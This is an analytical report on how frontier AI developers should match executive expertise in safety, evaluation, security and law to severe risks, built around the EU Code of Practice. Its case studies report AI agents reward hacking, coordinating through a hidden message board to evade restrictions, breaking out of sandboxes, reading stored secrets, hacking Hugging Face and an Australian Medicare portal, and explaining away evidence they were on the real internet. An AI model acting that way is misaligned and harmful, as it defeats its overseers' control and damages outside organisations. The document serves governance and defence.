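# Matching executive expertise to risk at frontier AI developers, and auditing the gaps

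## Frontier AI developers, their risks and the people who answer for them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, analyse documents, hold a conversation and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known of the few such companies. The independent experts who drafted the European Union's safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their opening statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the rules from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

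At each company, a small group of senior managers, the executive team, decides what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. A board of directors oversees them. Some of these decisions affect severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Judging those risks well takes some knowledge of fields that an ordinary management career does not cover.

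### Where executives raise or lower the risk

Development starts with a training run, in which a large cluster of chips spends weeks or months adjusting the numbers that make up the model, called model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Staff then refine the model and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, what it tends to do, or whether a safeguard works. Employees often use the model inside the company before any customer does. The company then releases it, sometimes to a small group of customers first, and afterwards monitors it for misuse and accidents.

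For some risks, the decision to release a model comes too late. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that a model can do harm before release if an employee misuses it, a thief copies it or it takes harmful actions while running on its own. They add that outside checks on developers mostly do not cover the use of models inside the company. So an executive who approves a training run, or gives a new model access to the company's code and the internet, has already taken on risk. The same is true of whoever decides how strong containment must be, meaning the technical limits that keep a model in training or under test away from outside systems.

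OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards before release for any model that reaches the level it labels "High". At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares this policy with those of eleven other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

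Companies that follow the EU rules promise to go ahead with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, add safeguards and assess it again. Under the deadlines in the Future of Life Institute's text, a company must send regulators a first report within two days of learning that its model played a part in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Those deadlines are too short for anyone to learn industrial control systems or network forensics, so the company needs that knowledge beforehand.

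The decisions also come up often. Gomez and colleagues cite figures from 2024 indicating that major models are released roughly 110 days apart and that the computation used in training grows four- to fivefold a year. If a single developer kept that pace, its executives would face about three release decisions a year, each for a model that might differ materially from the last.

### The EU Code of Practice and its legal standing

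The rules mentioned so far come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is not law, but the EU AI Act is, and its Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

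CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the Act rather vague on how a company should meet these duties, and the Code supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign still has every duty in the Act and must show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a stand-in until European standards take effect.

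The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, and CSET noted in July 2025 that it had already refused to sign. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many firms run severe risks, because the safety chapter matters only to the few that build the most advanced models. Most of the leading American developers, though not Meta, have signed that chapter, which makes it the closest thing to a common standard.

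### The four risks that every signatory must assess

The chapter specifies four systemic risks that signatories must consider. They must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is that a model enables an attack or accident with such weapons or materials. A model can help people make a weapon they could not have made otherwise, or help capable people make a worse one. OpenAI's thresholds reflect this distinction, with "High" for a model that gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" for, among other things, one that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

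Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For instance, a model might detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, that incidents such as the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur. (Hugging Face is a platform on which developers share models; agents are models that act on their own over many steps.) The hack was far from a permanent loss of control, but it fits the Code's definition because people could not reliably direct the agents.

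Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. Models can contribute by automatically finding weaknesses, writing code that exploits them, and running many attacks at once. The Hugging Face hack also belongs in this category. An executive who knew only about network security, or only about the behaviour of autonomous models, would have understood only part of it, so sorting risks into separate categories can mislead a company about which executives it needs.

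Harmful manipulation is the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to strategically distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. It is the risk that developers' own policies cover least. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA had policies that covered manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic did not, yet both signed the Code and so must give the EU an assessment of manipulation risk. Meta's policy covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

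A developer's risk profile lists the severe risks it runs and how likely and grave each one is, given its models, products and plans. Two signatories can face the same four categories of risk and still have quite different profiles. A company that sells coding agents to thousands of businesses faces a greater risk from cyber offence than one that uses a similar model only for internal research, though loss of control may well be a greater risk for the research company.

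### Theft of the model and legal exposure

The Code treats theft of model weights as a security problem, not as a fifth systemic risk, but it deserves its own entry in an executive team's list of risks. A thief takes the company's most valuable asset and gains a dangerous tool, since they can run the model without the company's monitoring and try to remove any safeguards. Gomez and colleagues stress that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop someone from copying it.

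Signatories to the Code must plan for attacks by both outsiders and insiders. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's text describes the outside attacker as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. It counts AI models among the possible insiders. The one exemption is that a company need not protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

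Legal exposure is a risk to the company more than to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement started a year later, but models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

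The Commission has started to use these powers. On 29 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises the providers, sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety, security and independent testing. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that providers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and that an insufficient answer can lead the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more about their recent safety incidents: how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Answering these questions requires both legal and engineering expertise.

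### Safety frameworks and the judgement they leave open

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve policies at the end of 2025. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

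Signatories of the Code must also have a framework. It must describe who is responsible for which part of managing the risks and estimate when the company will have a model that crosses the next risk tier. The company chooses how much risk it will accept, but, as CSET points out, the Code requires it to choose beforehand so that it can't change the limit just before a launch.

The wording of the thresholds still leaves much to judgment. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" assistance to a novice, and Anthropic's, in the version METR compared, is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Neither term sets a numerical cutoff, so somebody has to judge whether a set of test results meets the threshold, usually with a release date approaching.

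### Credentials, capability and judgement

A company can claim expertise because it employs a biologist with a doctorate, has a team that runs good tests, or has an executive who understands what the tests mean. It can have any one of these without the others. This distinction is an analytical one, not an industry standard, but without it a count of impressive CVs can be mistaken for evidence of all three.

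A specialist's credentials are evidence about one person's training. A virologist's doctorate is good evidence that she understands viruses, but weak evidence that she can measure how much a language model helps an amateur grow a virus.

According to METR, Anthropic measured that for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much the model helped novices, testing whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and using a published set of biology questions. This takes a team of people who know the biology, people who can get the best performance out of a model, and people who can design a trial. The Code sets qualifications for such evaluators.

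An executive doesn't need the laboratory skills but does need to know where the results could be wrong, or they will approve whatever the team presents. The testers may not have gotten the model to do its best, a failure the Code calls "under-elicitation" and requires signatories to allow for in their safety margins. The results might also change if users gave the model better tools or more computing time. The executive must also have the authority to delay the release and be willing to use it, since without that authority they can only object in writing.

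Outside assessors have trouble seeing any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' published policies, and one criterion is whether the company has people who can advise and challenge management on risk. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 50% on that criterion. Its policy sets up a governance board made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel, and the scorers wrote that this board "can be assumed to play an advice and challenge role". That assumption may be fair when scoring a document, but it is based on four job titles and doesn't show whether anyone on the board could find the flaw in a biology evaluation.

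### Why the question is still open

In 2024 a research agenda for the corporate governance of frontier AI developers proposed five priorities: risk assessment, incident reporting, committee design, risk awareness among staff, and the definition of senior management and board roles. It recommended that a company define these roles by listing its business functions and making someone in senior leadership responsible for each. It would then be easy to determine which skills and experience each post demands.

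That last step looks too optimistic. "Research" is one function, but the person who runs it at a frontier developer makes decisions about weapons biology, computer security and the control of autonomous models. Knowing that someone runs research does not establish how much they must know about each. The agenda effectively leaves this unsettled, since its open questions include what level of technical expertise senior leadership roles should require and in which domains committee members need it.

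Later work has addressed parts of this question but hasn't settled it. The Code of 2025 assigns the management of systemic risk to "suitable" executives but doesn't specify what makes an executive suitable. Many writers have also described how little boards know about AI. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites one survey in which two-thirds of directors said that their boards don't know enough, and another in which 23% described themselves as fluent. These figures cover companies in general, most of which buy or use AI. Their directors have to judge whether a tool is reliable and lawful, which is much easier than judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

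Gomez and colleagues found that assurance inside frontier developers had received comparatively little attention. They propose auditing governance itself, covering board oversight, release decisions and how staff escalate concerns. They consider such audits cheap, with little need for specialised technical tools. This seems right for checking that a release decision went through the proper committee, but checking whether the committee understood what it approved would take an auditor who knows the subject, and such auditors are expensive and hard to find.

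The broadest recent survey of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), does not address the matter. It covers risk planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. To keep the scope manageable, it leaves out the activities that cut across all of these stages, which other authors group under "risk governance". It also warns against reading a short list of open problems in an area as a sign of progress, because it may only mean that nobody yet understands the area well enough to state its problems.

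## The safety, evaluation, security and legal expertise that the risks call for

The people who judge severe risks at a frontier developer draw on four kinds of expertise. Safety specialists study what a model tends to do and work on the safeguards around it. Evaluators measure what it can do. Security staff guard against theft and keep models contained. Lawyers determine what the company owes to regulators, victims and testing partners. This division is an aid to analysis, not an industry standard. The incidents of 2026 mostly happened at the boundary between two of these fields.

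### Safety

Safety covers several professions. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Safeguards engineers build defences against misuse, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Subject specialists, such as virologists and chemists, know how the feared harm would happen in practice. Executives depend on these experts when deciding whether a training run should continue, which safeguards a release needs and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

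A good alignment researcher can spot trouble in model behaviour that a general manager would think too minor to justify discarding expensive training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, staff noticed a model in training addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Staff recognised this as reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly, and the company discarded three days of training.

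By spring the company was producing training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for defects, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. People agree to a freeze that long only if they already believe that a badly built practice task can help produce a dangerous model.

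Anthropic has some evidence for that belief. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated on or could cheat on, then ran it through simulated security tests. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked simulated outside systems. In other tests, it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment is decent evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't reliably show how often the mechanism causes harm, because another language model simulated the computer systems and Anthropic was testing its own products.

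Safeguards work requires a different way of thinking, which is to ask how a protection will fail. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to assess whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them and how likely they are to weaken. The assessment must cover how the safeguards hold up under attack, for instance from users who try to talk the model out of its restrictions or retrain it. The Code also encourages methods that remove dangerous biological help without unduly reducing useful biomedical help, and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort. A company that wants this precision needs a biologist to identify the dangerous knowledge and an engineer to build a filter that separates it from the rest.

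The subject specialist matters even earlier, when the company works out how a harm might unfold. A biologist can say which step in making a weapon amateurs usually fail at. A model that helps with that step may be a serious concern even if it gets a modest score on a biology quiz, whereas a high score means little if the model helps only with steps that any textbook covers. Covering the whole risk profile takes more than one specialist, because a virologist has no particular insight into radiological material, and manipulation of public opinion is a matter for social scientists.

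The Code's list of indicative qualifications covers only evaluators, so companies have to set their own tests of competence for alignment and safeguards staff. A record of catching real problems is probably the best evidence. Anthropic's February decision and a filter that skilled attackers have tried and failed to defeat would both count.

When safety expertise is missing, people dismiss alarms they should act on. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which left flawed ones in training for longer than they should have been. Anthropic describes a system strained by volume and doesn't say that the reviewers lacked expertise. But an executive can't tell whether alarms were dismissed because of overload or lack of expertise unless someone competent re-checks a sample.

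### Evaluation

Companies apply most capability thresholds using test results, so a company that declares a model below a threshold is relying on its evaluators. They design the tests, get the model to perform at its best and work out how much the results prove.

A generalist is most likely to misread the statistics, because a failed test looks like proof that the model can't do the task. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. If evaluators run the test 50 times, they have a 36% chance of seeing no successes. They need about 150 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

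Real failures can be much rarer than that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about one in 23,500, though the runs varied too much for this to be a fixed rate. A check of a few hundred transcripts would very probably have missed all six.

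Trials with human participants have the same weakness. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a planning exercise unaided and 40% can with a model's help. By the standard calculation, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten in each group, it would miss this doubling more than four times out of five. The company could then truthfully report that it found no significant effect, even though it had learned almost nothing.

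A larger sample can't fix every problem with a test's design. Samwald and colleagues require internal validity (the results are accurate in the test setting), external validity (the results are a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility (other people using the same data and methods get consistent results). For example, a multiple-choice biology quiz can be perfectly reproducible and still be a bad guide to what an amateur could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

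Evaluators also need to be skilled at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. An evaluator who only types questions into a chat window will underestimate the model, perhaps badly, so evaluators may give it more computing time, better tools or extra training. The Code requires them at least to match what the malicious users in the company's own risk scenarios could achieve, and to match the tools that ordinary customers are expected to have. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

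Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers who should do this work. The team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, and the appendix gives three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or comparable experience in research or engineering that bears on the risk
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk, which other researchers have peer-reviewed or use widely
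- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is too new, equivalent experience from study or from a field with transferable knowledge

Each team member needs only one of these qualifications. The requirement to combine technical skill with subject knowledge is harder to meet, because it applies to the team as a whole. For example, three biologists with doctorates would each qualify individually, but they would not make a qualified team if none of them had skill in testing models.

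Under the appendix, the company should also give the team access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The team also needs the relevant training data and past results, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to fix bugs that might make the model look weaker than it is. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, or about a quarter of the 110 days between major releases in the figures from 2024. These requirements apply to the full assessment that must precede a release, and companies may use lighter automated checks at other points in development.

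Of the three qualifications, having built a method that others use is probably the best evidence of competence, because other researchers have had a chance to find its flaws. A company could also test candidates itself, for example by giving them an old evaluation with a known defect and seeing whether they find it. Executives can also read some of the raw results, since the report that a signatory sends to the AI Office before release must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An executive would learn more from reading those with an evaluator for an hour than from the summary score.

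Poor evaluations tend to produce reassuring results. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents revealed. Anthropic has since added tests for it, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no legitimate solution. The company calls the field unsettled science and doesn't blame its staff. That seems fair, since even excellent evaluators can only run tests that somebody has thought of. For the same reason, a qualified team and a clean result don't guarantee that a model is safe.

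### Security

Security expertise helps a company decide where to keep its model weights, who can access them, what a model under test can connect to, and when to shut something down.

Under the Code, each signatory must first set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. To protect unreleased weights, the Code calls for a registry of every device and location that stores them, encryption, and a check at least every six months on which people and software have access. A generalist can check that these measures are in place, but it takes a security specialist to judge which attackers would still get through.

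*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, sets out a widely used scale of five security levels, defined by the kind of attacker that a company could probably stop. The Code cites the report as relevant guidance.

| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
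| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The Code requires signatories to plan for a group of ten outside attackers, which closely resembles RAND's description of a cybercrime syndicate. A company could therefore meet the Code's minimum, roughly SL3, and still be vulnerable to attack by a determined government.

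Outsiders can't easily tell where developers now stand on this scale. Signatories must tell the AI Office how far their security aligns with guidance such as RAND's, but the public gets at most a summary without the sensitive details. Anthropic has disclosed some information about its own security. In early April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It doesn't claim to have reached any RAND level, and a list of improvements isn't enough to determine one.

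The evidence from OpenAI is less encouraging. In July 2026 its own agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Code counts such agents as insiders, and stopping insiders is part of SL3. The research environment where this happened would probably not have stopped a skilled human insider either, though one incident there isn't enough to judge how well OpenAI protects its weights.

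The Code requires background checks on anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise an insider threat, and periodic tests of staff integrity. It also requires sandboxes to guard against the models themselves. Containment used to be a fairly routine engineering task, but it now requires someone who will treat the model as a capable intruder and ask what other barriers remain once it has defeated the first.

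The Code's security appendix lists no professional qualifications. It relies on tests of the defences, such as simulated attacks and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. It also calls for regular independent reviews where "internal expertise is inadequate", but this rule works only if the company recognises that its expertise is inadequate. An executive might ask the head of security which attackers the company can't currently stop. A confident answer of "none" would be a bad sign.

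Developers with weak security expertise often rely on a single barrier. Anthropic found that in its cyber evaluations it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several layers of defence.

### When an evaluation becomes a security incident

To measure how dangerous a model is at hacking, a company has to ask a version with reduced safeguards to break into something. Evaluators want the test to be realistic and to show the model's full ability, while security staff want the model isolated. OpenAI and Anthropic each had both kinds of expert in 2026, yet at both companies a model under test broke into other organisations' systems.

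Several groups of staff at OpenAI saw parts of the problem, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

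At that point, the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI worked out its role on 20 July, after another alert.

In security terms, the response of 5 July was reasonable, since staff found a hole and closed it. An alignment researcher would have worried more about the agents, which were supposed to work separately but had started cooperating to get around their restrictions. Closing one hole would not stop that cooperation, and the agents had a new message board within days.

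OpenAI similarly concludes that recognising such behaviour can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training, the team that refines a model after its initial training. It blames weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on, and does not report a shortage of people in any of these areas. It is now specifying which teams must join a response and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. It expects the relevant teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

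The design of the test also played a part. The evaluation, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had also let agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure their full ability, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board. Choosing which tasks to include and how much effort to permit is an ordinary part of evaluation, but these choices changed how much containment the test needed, so a security team had to know about them to set the right level.

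Most of the public information about May and June comes from OpenAI. The research firms METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have".

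According to both documents, OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring methods, and a known event is easier to catch than a new one. Before the incident, OpenAI already had monitors of this type but wasn't running them on these evaluations.

Anthropic's failure was simpler. It ran some of its evaluations with Irregular, an outside testing company, and the two misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the connection was open and neither company noticed. In three incidents, the earliest in April 2026, models found real organisations online, treated them as part of the exercise and broke into their systems. The worst incident exposed several hundred rows of one organisation's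 production data.

Anthropic lists the checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every route to the internet before the evaluation began, monitoring the runs as they happened, and reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. None of these checks requires rare expertise, but neither company seems to have had a person whose job was to confirm that the sandbox was closed.

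Anthropic's security drive began in the same month as the earliest incident. Anthropic says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had 150 extra people working on security and related problems, yet a basic error in a partner's test environment went unnoticed for about three months. This suggests that a company can't close its gaps just by adding more experts of one kind.

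The company's view of the cause also changed. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By the end of August it was describing them as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which models explained away the evidence that they were on the real internet. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An executive who had read only the July account might have paid for better sandboxes without changing how the models were trained.

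Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox with no internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts, and confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may turn out to be false. A security engineer wouldn't normally edit a prompt, and an evaluator might not think of its wording as containment, so a practice like this is likely to come only from people who have worked on the problem together.

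### Legal

After an incident, a company needs lawyers to help decide whether it must report the incident, to whom, how soon and in what words. Long before any incident, lawyers also write the contracts that bind testing partners.

Signatories to the EU Code must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to.

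| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The initial report covers seven items, including the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, and what the company has done or plans to do. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must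 keep the records for at least five years.

American states set different deadlines for reporting incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. From then on, a company that discovers a serious breach on a Monday might have to report it to New York by Thursday, to the EU by Saturday and to California by the Tuesday 15 days later. The three regimes also define incidents differently, so an event may qualify as an incident under one and not another.

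A competent lawyer can tell engineers on the first day of an incident which facts trigger a reporting deadline and which can wait. This is hard because careful engineers tend to want to understand an incident fully before describing it to anyone. The Code removes two of the usual reasons for delay. A company that lacks some of the required information can say so in its report, and signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A manager who knows neither provision will probably delay the report.

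Authorities other than AI regulators may also investigate an incident. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. A log that an engineer deletes in a routine clean-up could be evidence in such a case, and a lawyer who learns about the incident a week later can't recover it.

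Writing contracts with testing partners takes the same mix of knowledge. Samwald and colleagues set some of the terms, which require outside evaluators to have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs. Under separate terms for research on released models, the company must not retaliate against evaluators who comply with certain conditions, and its disclosure procedure can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

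Those terms protect the evaluators' independence, but they would not have prevented Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular. To prevent it, a contract would also have to state who verifies that the sandbox is closed, who watches the run, who may stop it and who tells the victim if something escapes. Lawyers and engineers would probably need to draft these terms together, because a lawyer alone might accept "no internet access" without asking how anyone will check it, and an engineer alone might leave the whole matter to an email.

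Admission to practise law shows that a person may give legal advice, but it is weak evidence that they can read a security engineer's notes and recognise a serious incident. A rehearsal would be more informative. For example, the company could give its lawyers and security staff an invented incident and see whether they produce the seven items within two days. The Code doesn't require such an exercise.

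### Late notice about Australia's Medicare portal

A breach in Australia by an OpenAI agent is the clearest case of a security matter that needed legal judgement early. In June 2026, the agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

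Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about a day and a half later.

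Australia was responsible for some of the delay, because the news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies. But OpenAI made that kind of delay more likely by emailing a public inbox. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the timing and the manner of the notification "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

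The email was competent as a message from one security team to another. It described the weakness, stated what the model had and hadn't touched, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence, as people often do when they find a flaw in someone else's software. But in this case OpenAI's own agent had broken into a government system, and a lawyer would probably have noticed that difference at once. Australia has since set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime.

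OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said the company wanted more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Kwon described a company that treated the breach as a technical question and left its legal and diplomatic side unaddressed for weeks. He did not say the company lacked lawyers, and it would be wrong to infer that it did.

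OpenAI's other disclosures were much faster. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and on the following Monday notified Irregular and the victims it could reach. The Hugging Face case was already public and the victim was a company in the same industry, which may explain part of the difference. In Australia, the victim was a foreign government that did not know about the breach, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email.

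Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned to inform those affected "even with partial information", which is close to what the EU Code already expects in reports to regulators. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises immediate notice and regular updates. When another hack affected the state of New South Wales, OpenAI alerted the government within 48 hours, which is some early evidence of improvement. The task has also grown, as OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Each notice may raise questions about who should receive it and which country's law applies.

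## Deriving required expertise from a risk profile and measuring the gap

A count of OpenAI's lawyers would not have predicted the late notice to Australia. To find such a gap before an incident, a developer has to start from the decisions its people will face, not from a headcount. It can do so in seven steps:

1. List the severe risks the company runs.
2. Write a scenario for each one, from the first mistake to the harm.
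3. Name the decisions that could stop the scenario.
4. State the competence that each decision needs.
5. Record who has that competence and also has the authority to act.
6. Score the gap between what the decision needs and what those people have.
7. Test the score by changing the assumptions behind it.

This method is an illustration, not an industry standard. Its parts have precedents in risk management, bank regulation and cybersecurity staffing, but no frontier developer appears to have published a trial of the full method.

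### From a risk to a named person

For the first two steps, a developer can borrow from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), which adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation. The framework calls for developers to start with the risks already in the research literature and to leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer must also justify the omission in writing. Under this rule, a developer can't drop a risk merely because nobody on its staff understands it.

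A list of risks drawn from the literature will miss new ones, so Campos and colleagues add open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company look for hazards without a fixed set of categories. In their example, an older risk assessment might have considered only what a model learned in training, but a model that can take in very long documents may use papers supplied by the user to help with things it never learned. The company then has to revise its assessment and possibly reconsider who is competent to make one.

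The scenario in the second step breaks a risk into separate events. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation draw event trees, which run forward from an initial event, and fault trees, which run backward from a failure to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI, giving priority to the most severe and probable harms. They also want the company to record which experts took part, which helps anyone who later reviews the scenario's quality.

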